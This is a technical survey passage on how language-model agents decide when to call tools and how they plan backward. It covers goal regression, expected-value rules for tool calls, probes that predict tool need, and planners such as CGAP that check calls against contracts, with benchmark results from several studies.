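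LLM-Regress still needs the goal and the operators to use the same words. If the user asks for heated bread and the only suitable operator makes bread toasted, the relevance test finds no match. *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* (Liu, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a planner whose facts and operators are written in ordinary language. (PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for planning problems.) The planner uses common-sense judgments to decide whether an action's effect implies a goal condition, and regression then determines what the agent needs to observe.

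*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the results. NL-PDDL completed 94% of ALFWorld tasks when the goals and actions used the same words, and 91% when they used different ones, such as "hot" and "heated". ReAct with examples completed 81% and 79%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, completed only 44% of the tasks with mismatched words. It solved all 59 tasks whose goal conditions appeared in the operators and none of the other 75.

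Nukapotula and colleagues' own system did better still, completing 98.5% of tasks in both cases. A language model proposes a whole plan, a program reports the first action whose preconditions fail, and the model revises the plan, all without regression. One further call to the model translates the goal into the terms the operators use. The system used about twice as many tokens as NL-PDDL. Since the comparison reuses published scores for NL-PDDL, a better language model may account for some of the difference. Still, a system can score highly on these tasks without regression, provided that something checks the plan against the operators.

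### Asking, preparing or assuming

A language model that lacks a fact can assume it. To prevent this, the prompt in *CausGround* (2026), a planning system for robots, instructs the model to leave unobserved facts unknown and to look for actions that would supply missing prerequisites. The model may not follow these instructions.

*Teaching LLMs to Ask* (Qu, 2026) builds the distinction into a program called SQ-BCP. The language model proposes actions and labels each precondition as satisfied, violated or unknown. For an unknown precondition, the program first looks for a preparatory action that would establish it, such as taking a measurement. If several attempts fail, it asks one question. If the answer doesn't help, it discards the proposed action. The program searches forward from the present situation and backward from the goal, then checks the resulting plan against fixed constraints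 before accepting it.

Qu tested SQ-BCP on how-to guides from WikiHow and on recipes, after removing some of the requirements from each task. A simulated user answered questions truthfully, and every method could ask. These are the percentages of plans that used resources the user didn't have:

| Method | WikiHow | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 83.2% | 64.1% |
| ReAct | 76.9% | 59.9% |
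| Self-Ask, which prompts the model to ask questions | 26.0% | 15.7% |
| SQ-BCP | 14.9% | 5.8% |

Most of the improvement came from asking questions. Adding labels and checks removed roughly half of the remaining violations. ReAct could also ask the user questions but still did badly, so access to a user wasn't enough. Self-Ask's plans matched the wording of the reference solutions slightly better than SQ-BCP's did, so similarity to a reference solution is a poor guide to whether a plan will work.

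The language model assigns the labels and can get them wrong. In Qu's worked example, the task is to make a toy car from a wooden table, and one proposal is to cut the legs into wheels. The model marks "legs are cylindrical" as unknown, although the table's description already gives their shape as rectangular. With the correct label, "violated", the program could have rejected the proposal without asking anything.

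SQ-BCP also asks its user many questions, about 13.5 per task when the most requirements were hidden. The softbot weighed the effort of a search against the nuisance of a question, whereas SQ-BCP always tries preparation before asking. That order is sensible when the preparation is a measurement, but less so when it costs money. For example, the program could plan to buy a saw before asking whether the user already owns one.

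## Calls the model could do without: need, benefit and cost

A classical planner treats every fact as either available or missing. The distinction is less clear for a language model, which may produce a fact from memory but be right only some of the time. For the weather request about Paris and Nice, a planner would schedule all seven calls. But most language models can state the coordinates of Paris without a tool and can usually work out Monday's date from today's, though none can produce next Monday's forecast from memory.

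These agents therefore need more than the softbot planner's rule of skipping a lookup when the answer is already on record. Whether to call a tool also depends on how likely the model is to be right without it, how much the tool would help, and how much the call costs.

### The expected-value rule

In decision theory, the general rule is that an agent should make a call if its expected gain exceeds its cost. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) traces this way of valuing information to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that can ask their users questions, where the cost is the user's effort. The gain depends on the stakes, so the same uncertainty may justify a question about a medical diagnosis but not one about a casual game.

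For a tool call, let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right without the tool. Let $r$ be the probability that the tool repairs an answer that would have been wrong, and $h$ the probability that it spoils one that would have been right. If a right answer is worth $V$ more than a wrong one and the call costs $c$, the agent should call the tool when

$$V\,\big[(1-p)\,r - p\,h\big] > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{r - c/V}{r + h}.$$

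Suppose a right answer is worth \$1 more than a wrong one and a search costs 5 cents. The search corrects 80% of wrong answers but makes 10% of right ones wrong, for instance by returning pages about something else with the same name.

| Chance of being right without the search | Chance with the search | Value of the gain | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 53 cents | yes |
| 0.85 | 0.885 | 3.5 cents | no, it costs more than it gains |
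| 0.95 | 0.895 | −5.5 cents | no, even if it were free |

The break-even point is a probability of about 0.83. If a right answer were worth \$10, the search in the middle row would gain 35 cents and be worth making. Raising the value of a right answer wouldn't justify the search in the bottom row, because that search makes the answer worse on average.

The planner's rule is a special case. If the model certainly lacks the fact ($p = 0$) and the tool always supplies it ($r = 1$), the call is worth making whenever the fact is worth more than the call. If the model certainly has the fact ($p = 1$), the call can't help.

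*OverAct* (2026) expresses the choice in terms of two mistakes, missing a call that the task needs and making one that it doesn't. If these cost $c^-$ and $c^+$, and the task needs the tool with probability $\theta$, the agent should call it when

$$\theta > \frac{c^+}{c^+ + c^-}.$$

If a missed call is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. Most calls near that threshold will be unnecessary, so a high rate of unnecessary calls doesn't by itself show bad judgment.

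An agent can underestimate what a tool call costs. Ye and colleagues point out that a tool's output stays in the conversation and the model processes it again on every later turn. An unhelpful call early in a run therefore costs more than the same call at the end. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that tools with no price of their own accounted for 4–12% of the cost of a run. Ye and colleagues suggest that agents ignore this cost because training that rewards only a correct final answer gives a model no reason to make fewer calls.

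### When searching helps and when it hurts

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures these quantities for each question. In the paper's terms, a model *needs* a tool if its answer without the tool falls below an acceptable standard. The tool's *utility*, which can be negative, is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. A call is *affordable* if its utility justifies its cost. If the budget allows only $K$ calls, the best policy is to make them on the $K$ questions with the highest utility.

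Need limits utility, because a tool call can't improve an answer that would be perfect without it. Need is easier to estimate than utility, since it depends only on the model and the question. Estimating utility also requires predicting what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

Wu and colleagues tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three search tasks and three calculator tasks. In the main search task, each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. A second model checked the paragraphs against the web, and the score was the share of claims it judged correct. These are the results for four of the seven models, with the share of questions on which the model searched in brackets:

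| Model | No search | Compulsory search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

On average, GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from searching, even when it could choose when to search. The hindsight policy searched only slightly more often and scored 0.94, so the model was searching on the wrong questions. Part of this gap is luck, however, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and the hindsight policy keeps the better of two attempts at each question. That would raise the score even if search had no effect. A second run without search would show how much of the gap is due to luck.

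Searching often made good answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B scored at least 0.9 on 150 of the 500 questions without searching, and compulsory search moved 48 of these answers (32%) into a lower score band. Among the other 350 questions, search improved 154 answers (44%). Some of the apparent damage may be chance, since an answer selected for its high score is more likely to score lower than higher when the model answers again.

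One case shows how a search can make an answer worse. When asked about "Sky Blue" without searching, GPT-OSS-120B described the color, and every claim was correct. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. The model then wrote about the two clubs, and its score fell to 0.58.

Even a reliable tool can make answers worse. All six open models scored lower on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, when they had to use a calculator. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.18 to 0.02. The calculator makes no arithmetic errors, but the model still has to work out what to enter and what to do with the result. When the task was only to square a long number, the calculator raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.81 to 1.00. The chance that a call spoils an answer therefore depends on the model and the task as well as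 the tool, so a developer can't look it up in the tool's contract.

Wu and colleagues told the models how much each call cost and how many they had left. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they routinely exceeded the budget. When they had to work out the remaining calls themselves, none stayed within the budget.

### Estimating need from inside the model

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to separate tasks that need a tool from tasks that don't. Its 18 environments cover three kinds of need:

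- **Scale:** the model knows the operation, but the numbers may be too large. Adding 20 and 20 needs no tool, while multiplying two numbers in the billions does.
- **Knowledge:** the model may or may not have learned the fact. The hard tasks ask about invented people and events, which no model can have seen.
- **Execution:** the model knows the rules but may lose track over many steps, as when it traces a long program by hand.

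Without tools, six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. Given tools but no instruction about when to use them, they made far more calls than they needed. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

Prompting reduced the number of calls but removed useful ones as well. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. Telling them that tools were expensive cut 0.55 calls per easy task and lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. On hard tasks, it cut 0.35 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, almost three times as much per avoided call.

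Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting helped on some easy tasks but caused failures elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether a model's need for a tool could be predicted from its *hidden states*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They labeled each training task by whether the model could solve it without tools, and trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the hidden states. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs the tool than to a random task that doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

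To use this signal, a program runs the probe before the model answers. It then starts the model's response with a sentence saying either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The change in accuracy varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2.

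The probe may be detecting how hard a task looks, for example from the length of an expression, rather than whether the particular model can solve it. Sun and colleagues tested this with a second probe trained only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, it reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original probe. Labels based on the model's own performance helped, but much of the benefit could come from visible difficulty. On six sets of ordinary factual questions, where difficulty is less visible, the original probe's AUROC dropped to between 0.67 and 0.80 without retraining.

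Wu and colleagues found a similar signal for need in their open models, and a classifier trained on it raised Mistral Small's score on the main search task from 0.70 to 0.79. Predicting utility from hidden states was less reliable. This difference fits the expected-value rule, in which $p$ describes the model alone, while $r$ and $h$ also depend on what the tool returns. Both methods require access to hidden states, so developers who can reach a model only through a company's interface generally can't use them.

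### Where the decision goes wrong

A model could make a bad tool call because it lacks information about its own limits, or because that information doesn't affect its choice. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to separate these causes. They had four small Qwen3 and Llama 3 models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if any of its ten answers was wrong. One model could therefore need a tool for a question that another could answer without one.

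The models' decisions disagreed with this measure on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8–41.8% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38.2% of problems and missed a necessary one on 3.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B missed a necessary call on 39.0%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B missed more necessary calls than it made unnecessary ones, so a general instruction to call tools more or less often wouldn't fix its behavior.

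Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect need and another to predict whether the model would call the tool. In most mismatches in the two models they traced in detail, the first probe was right about whether the tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. In the last layers, just before the model starts its response, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the hidden states. They conclude that the main failure lies between recognizing the need and acting on it.

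The evidence supports this only in part. The researchers trained the need probe on labels they supplied, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to judge its own ability. The signal was also weaker on factual questions than on arithmetic. However, when a program forced or blocked calls according to the probe's predictions, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA.

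The mismatch rates also depend on a strict definition of need, which counts a model as needing the tool even if it is right nine times out of ten. In the worked example, that model should answer directly, because its 0.9 chance of being right is above the search's break-even point of 0.83. Skipping some of the "missed" calls may therefore have been the right decision under the expected-value rule.

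Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found a similar gap without probes. They gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant paragraphs. After each result, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The models labeled 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless, yet most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled five results in a row useless. It stopped and answered at that point on only one of these questions, although it got 114 right when forced to.

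Each useless result should lower the estimate of $r$, the chance that another search will help, until another call isn't worth its cost. Zhang and colleagues stated a cost in the prompt, 0.05 per call against 1 for a correct answer, but the smallest models still searched until their last permitted action. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered more often, but regardless of what its searches had returned. A program that forced Haiku to answer after five useless results in a row raised its success rate from 0.50 to 0.60, averaged over working and failing tools. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, based its decision to stop partly on useless results without being prompted to, so the gap between when models stop and when they should may be narrower in newer models.

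### Combining the rule with regression

Regression shows which fact is missing and which later step needs it, but not whether the model's own answer would be good enough, so an agent also needs the expected-value rule. One way to combine them is to treat the model's memory as another source of the same fact, which takes almost no time or compute to use but is sometimes wrong. For the weather request, the forecast would still have only one source, but a planner would find two for the coordinates of Paris and use the rule to choose between them.

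The test has to cover the whole plan, because small risks add up. If the model supplies both cities' coordinates and both dates itself, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 81%. Regression helps by showing where the plan uses each fact, which affects how much an error matters. A slightly wrong latitude barely changes a forecast, but one wrong digit in a phone number can send the clinic's text to a stranger.

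Judging calls one at a time has the opposite problem, because it undervalues calls that prepare for later ones. In the dentist task, `search_events` returns an identifier that is useless to the user until the agent passes it to `update_event`. An agent that made only calls that improved its answer on their own would skip the search.

A second system named *ToolGate*, separate from the contract checker, is for agents that work with images and uses a measure with this limitation. It makes the agent choose an answer just before and just after each call. Most calls left the answer unchanged, and about as many calls corrected a wrong answer as spoiled a right one. Some of the calls with no immediate effect could still have prepared for a useful one. Regression can identify these calls because it derives each one from the step that needs it.

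An unknown fact isn't worth finding out if it wouldn't change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which agents plan for people who hold some of the relevant facts. A solver calculates how much each hidden fact could change the best decision, which shows whether the agent should ask about it.

Paturi and colleagues found that offering an unneeded tool reduced correct answers most when the tool did something close to what the question asked, such as a tool for definite integrals offered with a question about an indefinite one. A developer who estimates $p$ with no tools available may therefore overestimate how well the model will do when it has a tool but declines to use it. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment. When a model declined the tool, their program gave it the original question again without mentioning the tool.

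### When an auditor wants the call anyway

Someone responsible for the agent may object to skipping a call even when the model would answer correctly from memory, because only the call leaves a record of the answer's source. If an assistant texts a patient's details to a clinic, for example, an auditor may want evidence that the phone number came from the contact list.

In that case, the record is part of the task, so the developer should include it in the goal or the contracts. The contract for `send_text` could require `number_from_contacts` instead of `phone_number`, with `find_contact` as the only tool that adds it. Regression will then always include the lookup, however reliable the model's memory is. If a record is useful but not essential, the developer can add its value to the gain from the call.

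This also shows what the record costs. In the bottom row of the worked example, the search lowered the expected value of the answer by 5.5 cents and cost another 5 cents, so the record would have to be worth more than 10.5 cents per question to justify the search. With a contact list that almost never returns the wrong number, the record costs about as much as the call itself.

A record of a tool call doesn't prove that the model used the result in its answer. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trained a model that works with images to call tools only when it needs the evidence. In a sample of its runs, 78.8% of calls were both necessary and used. The remaining calls had the wrong target, used the wrong tool, repeated earlier evidence or returned evidence that the model didn't use. An auditor therefore has to compare the number in the text message with the number the lookup returned, which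 a program can do.

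## Backward planning by the language model and by a separate planner

A developer who wants an agent to plan backward can prompt the language model to reason from the goal, or have the model output the goal and a separate program compute the plan. Only the second approach requires contracts, but the program applies them the same way every time.

### Prompting a model to plan backward

Working backward should be easier when there are fewer options near the goal than near the start. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, give the example of a robot that must reach a bedroom at the end of a long hallway. The only way out of the bedroom is along the hallway, while many routes lead away from the robot's starting point. They measured this difference by counting the steps a simple search program needed in each direction.

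Ren and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three kinds of puzzle: finding the shortest path through a network, turning one list of numbers into another, and rearranging four blocks. The model wrote up to six candidate plans, checked them and submitted one. On the network puzzles, it generally did better in a given direction when the search program needed fewer steps in that direction. But when the prompt asked for the plan in reverse, from the goal to the start, it succeeded less often on every kind of puzzle. They suggest that this happens because models generate text from left to right and because of biases in their training data.

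Their remedy was to flip the problem. The model swaps the start and the goal, plans forward in the swapped problem, then reverses the order of the steps and replaces each with its opposite. For example, "put yellow on red" becomes "unstack yellow from red". These are some of the success rates:

| Puzzle | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Forward or flipped, chosen at random for each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
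| Network with two-way links, 12 nodes | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| Network with one-way links, 12 nodes | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% | 80.0% |
| Lists, using shift, reverse and swap | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Blocks | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

Flipping the problem removed most of the disadvantage, and combining the original and flipped versions worked best, partly because it made the plans more varied. In one blocks puzzle, GPT-4o's plans kept moving a block before unstacking it, and only the flipped version led to a different plan.

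Unlike goal regression, flipping requires every action to have an opposite and the final state to be fully specified. Some actions, such as sending a text, have no opposite. The goal of a blocks puzzle may specify only that red is on orange, so the model has to make up the rest of the final state before it can plan from it. Ren and colleagues attribute flipping's lower success on blocks puzzles to this need to fill in the state. Regression avoids the problem because a subgoal lists only the facts needed to reach the goal.

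### Backward steps with forward checks

*BAR* (Du, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a backward-planning agent for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. A diamond pickaxe requires diamonds, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on back to chopping wood. A backward planner can start with the recipe for the diamond pickaxe instead of having to choose its first steps when the goal is still far away, as a forward planner does.

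BAR prompts a language model to split the goal into one final step and the subgoals that this step requires. A program stores the step, puts the subgoals in a queue, and repeats the process for each subgoal until the queue is empty. It then reverses the stored steps to get the plan.

This resembles regression without operators, so the model has to supply the requirements of each step itself and can omit one. In one example, the plan has the player mine stone immediately after crafting a wooden pickaxe, although the player is above ground and the stone is below. An operator for mining stone would list being underground as a precondition, and regression would then include it in the subgoal.

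BAR looks for such gaps by reasoning forward. The model rates each step from 1 to 10 by how likely the next few steps are to be right. If the rating is below 5, the model plans forward from that step to the third step after it and merges the result into the original plan. In the example, this adds the missing instruction to dig down.

Du and colleagues tested BAR on 53 tasks in five groups, named after materials. They scored a plan by the percentage of its steps that matched an expert's plan at the same position:

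| Model and method | Stone | Iron | Diamond | Redstone | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, forward | 75.8 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 47.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4, backward | 73.3 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4, BAR | 87.9 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, forward | 69.0 | 74.7 | 55.2 | 43.7 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, backward | 22.5 | 53.3 | 29.5 | 13.6 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, BAR | 78.0 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 |

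The "backward" rows come from Reverse Chain, an earlier method that prompts a model to plan backward from the goal. It improved GPT-4's results considerably on the diamond and redstone tasks but worsened those of the much smaller Llama-3-8B on every task group. With BAR's decomposition and forward checks, both models did better than with forward planning on nearly every group.

Minecraft is a favourable test for backward planning because its recipes specify exactly what each item requires. Du and colleagues also chose only tasks with a single correct plan. Many tool-using tasks have several correct plans. The dentist request, for example, has 20 valid orders. The scoring is also harsh, since one missing step near the beginning can put every later step in the wrong position.

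Working backward can also supply a call's arguments. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) uses liquid-mixing tasks. In one, the goal is 5 litres containing 40% of the first liquid, 40% of the second and 20% of the third. A planner can't try every possible amount, but it can calculate from the goal that it should pour 2 litres of the first, 2 litres of the second and 1 litre of the third.

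Li and Kingsford use a prompt, MEDAKA, to instruct the model to use means-ends analysis and treat any unknown amount as a new subgoal. After each pour, the model lists the contents of every container. They report improvements with models from several companies. Because the prompt combines backward calculation with forward tracking, the results don't show how much each contributed.

### Backward chaining through an agent's memory

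An agent with a long conversation history can store it outside the prompt and retrieve only the parts it needs. The usual method is to look for stored text that resembles the user's latest message, which can miss an intermediate fact. Liang, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems*, address this with a system called GOAL-MEM. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieving text and adding it to the model's prompt.)

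Suppose Alice says that she liked the café she went to last week and asks which drink to try next. GOAL-MEM prompts a language model to turn this into a goal, "recommend drink *x* to Alice", and to list what would establish it:

- Alice likes flavour *y*.
- Drink *x* contains flavour *y*.
- The café Alice visited last week serves drink *x*.

The system searches the memory separately for each condition. It may find that the Momoco café serves a Kyoto Latte with matcha, but this doesn't satisfy the third condition until the system finds which café Alice visited. The model therefore adds the subgoal "Alice visited café *z* last week", and the system searches again.

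Before the system accepts a match, the language model checks that the values have the right types, agree with earlier matches and follow from the retrieved text. This is a looser version of unification because the model judges whether "matcha powder" and "matcha" mean the same thing.

Liang and colleagues added GOAL-MEM to eight memory systems and tested them on two sets of questions about long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Accuracy rose in every case. On LoCoMo, for instance, GOAL-MEM raised the accuracy of one common type of similarity search from 62.4% to 79.4% with Google's Gemma-4-26B, and from 63.1% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4 mini.

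GOAL-MEM's results were less consistent against forward methods, which rewrite the query or use what they have found so far to decide what to look for next. With Gemma, GOAL-MEM beat all four forward methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-5.4 mini, it did so in nine of 16, including only three of eight on LongMemEval, where many of the differences were within the margin of error.

Memory retrieval is an easy setting for backward chaining because looking up one memory doesn't erase another. Liang and colleagues found that following missing facts back through about three levels helped, while trying a second way to break down the original goal added little. This supports using backward reasoning to decide what to look up, but they didn't test whether a model can order actions that interfere with one another.

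### Two planning abilities

To plan backward, a planner must work out what each action requires and recognize when a subgoal is impossible, such as having a phone in low battery mode and normal power mode at once. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that these two tasks draw on separate abilities in language models.

They tested three families of open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. They then used a statistical method from educational testing to infer what abilities would best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their preferred model, the probability that language model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

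$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \, \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$ are the model's two abilities, and $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$ are how much of each the question requires. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 18%, and perfecting the first ability raises that chance to only 20%.

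Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. *Operational reasoning* covers whether an action can run, what state it produces and whether a given plan works. *Structural enumeration* covers which facts and actions are reachable and which facts are landmarks. Larger models and longer written reasoning improved operational reasoning but had little effect on structural enumeration.

This interpretation was tested by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable facts, which raised its accuracy on questions about reachable facts from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program represented the problem or enumerated its states incorrectly. Complete information didn't help with questions about landmarks, where accuracy was 53.8% without it and 52.3% with it. The evidence that a single ability underlies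 both kinds of question is therefore incomplete.

Huang and colleagues didn't test the strongest proprietary models, which are now very good at formal planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new problems in PDDL, the standard planning notation, without access to tools. The problems came from eight domains, and some involved hundreds of blocks. A program checked every plan. To see how much the models relied on familiar words, the researchers also replaced all the names with random strings:

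| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems overall than Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. In a domain where robots paint floor tiles and can trap themselves, Gemini solved 25 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 21. This suggests that the weakness in structural enumeration limits the strongest models less severely. But Gemini did much worse than the planner in some domains, such as the rover problems, where it solved 16 and the planner solved 31.

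The models could plan in any way, so these results don't show whether backward planning helps them. In its written reasoning on blocks problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers, a shortcut that people also know. Ren and colleagues' comparison is from 2024, and current models may no longer have the same difficulty planning backward.

### Giving the plan to a program

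Before models could solve such problems reliably, researchers tried dividing the work between a language model and other programs. Shrestha and colleagues describe two well-known approaches. In LLM+P, from 2023, a language model translates a request into PDDL and a classical planner solves the resulting problem. In LLM-Modulo, from 2024, a language model proposes plans and external programs check them.

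Language models have become good at translating goals for a planner, but they still make errors. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals written informally by video game testers. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 96% of the time. In the other 4% of cases, a planner could return a valid plan for the wrong goal.

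Both approaches also need a formal description of the actions, which ordinary tool catalogues don't contain. If a language model writes this description, the plan is only as reliable as the description. Shrestha and colleagues' system, Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning (CGAP), instead derives much of the description from the tools' schemas.

### How CGAP turns a catalogue into a plan

A schema names a tool's inputs, and sometimes its outputs. CGAP calls these names *fields* and keeps track of which fields have a value. For a tool $c$ with required inputs $\mathrm{In}(c)$ and possible outputs $\mathrm{Out}(c)$, a program creates an operator $a_c$:

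$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{pre}(a_c) &= \{\mathrm{Available}(p) : p \in \mathrm{In}(c)\} \cup K_c^{\mathrm{pre}}, \\
\mathrm{add}(a_c) &= \{\mathrm{Available}(p) : p \in \mathrm{Out}(c)\} \cup K_c^{+}, \\
\mathrm{del}(a_c) &= K_c^{-}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The sets marked $K$ are optional rules that a developer writes for conditions a schema doesn't cover, such as the need for cellular service. Without them, the operators have no delete effects. For the weather request about Paris and Nice, the tools become:

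| Tool | Fields it needs | Fields it makes available |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_city` | `city` | `lat`, `lon` |
| `resolve_date` | `day` | `date` |
| `forecast` | `lat`, `lon`, `date` | the forecast |

If a catalogue doesn't describe a tool's outputs, the program infers them from naming rules and documented connections between tools. Names have to match exactly after standardization, so if one tool returns `lat` and another needs `latitude`, the planner finds no connection unless a rule equates the two names.

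A language model then reads the request and lists the results the user wants, but not the steps for getting them. The weather request has three results: Monday's forecast for Paris, Monday's for Nice and Tuesday's for Nice. CGAP gives each one its own goal, $\mathrm{Success}(1)$, $\mathrm{Success}(2)$ and $\mathrm{Success}(3)$. It also creates a copy of the `forecast` operator for each goal, and only that copy can achieve the goal. This prevents CGAP from counting one forecast as three, or counting a forecast from earlier in the conversation as a new one.

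A planner searches forward from the current state for a shortest plan. It finds five actions: one city lookup, one date conversion and three forecasts. The agent has to make seven calls, but the planner finds fewer because it doesn't track which city a latitude belongs to.

The agent adds the missing calls during execution. After the forecast for Paris, the planner's state still contains a latitude, but the agent has no coordinates for Nice, so the language model proposes another city lookup. It later proposes a second date conversion. A program accepts a proposed call only if the call could help supply something a remaining result needs and the rest of the plan would still be valid afterward. The two additions bring the total from five planned calls to seven.

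CGAP finds extra calls that could help by tracing backward from each remaining result to the tools that supply its inputs, then to the tools that supply those tools' inputs. This backward chaining determines which supporting calls the model may add, and forward search orders the planned calls. The program can't determine whether an extra call is necessary, so it would accept a redundant second lookup for Paris.

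### Arguments with sources

In CGAP, the language model cites a source for each argument of a tool call, either a passage in the user's messages or a field in an earlier tool response. A program then copies the value from that source, converting its format if necessary. Because the model doesn't write the arguments itself, it can't make up a file identifier or a phone number. The developer can also allow default values.

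The model can still cite the wrong source, for example by requesting a forecast for Nice and citing the genuine coordinates of Paris. After the call, a language model given a second prompt compares the arguments and result with the user's request. The result counts as delivered only if this check finds enough evidence for it. If a call fails or its result doesn't pass the check, the planner computes a new plan.

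Checking afterward works for a weather forecast, because the agent can request another one, but it doesn't help with a text message already sent to the wrong person.

The abstraction can also produce a wrong plan. In the dentist example, if `search_events` and `create_event` both returned an `event_id`, a plan using either tool would be equally short, so the order of the tools in the catalogue would determine whether CGAP looked up the old appointment or created a new one.

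### What the two propositions guarantee

Shrestha and colleagues prove two propositions about CGAP. The first is that whenever the agent makes a call, the call's preconditions hold in CGAP's record of the state, and every argument comes from a cited source, a function the developer supplied or a permitted default. Each result marked as complete also has its own successful call that passed the check.

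The second proposition connects the agent's calls to valid plans:

- **Shortest plans:** any plan the search returns is valid and has the fewest possible actions.
- **Valid runs:** every run that reaches the goal corresponds to a valid plan, whatever the language model proposes along the way.
- **Impossible requests:** if the search examines every reachable state without finding a plan, no run that follows CGAP's rules can complete the request.

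The proof of the middle claim compares CGAP's record with what the operators predict. Let $x_j$ be the recorded state after the $j$th successful call, and $y_j$ the state that the operators for those calls would produce. A successful call may add only facts that its operator adds, and it must delete everything that its operator deletes. A failed call may delete facts but can't add any. It follows that

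$$x_j \subseteq y_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

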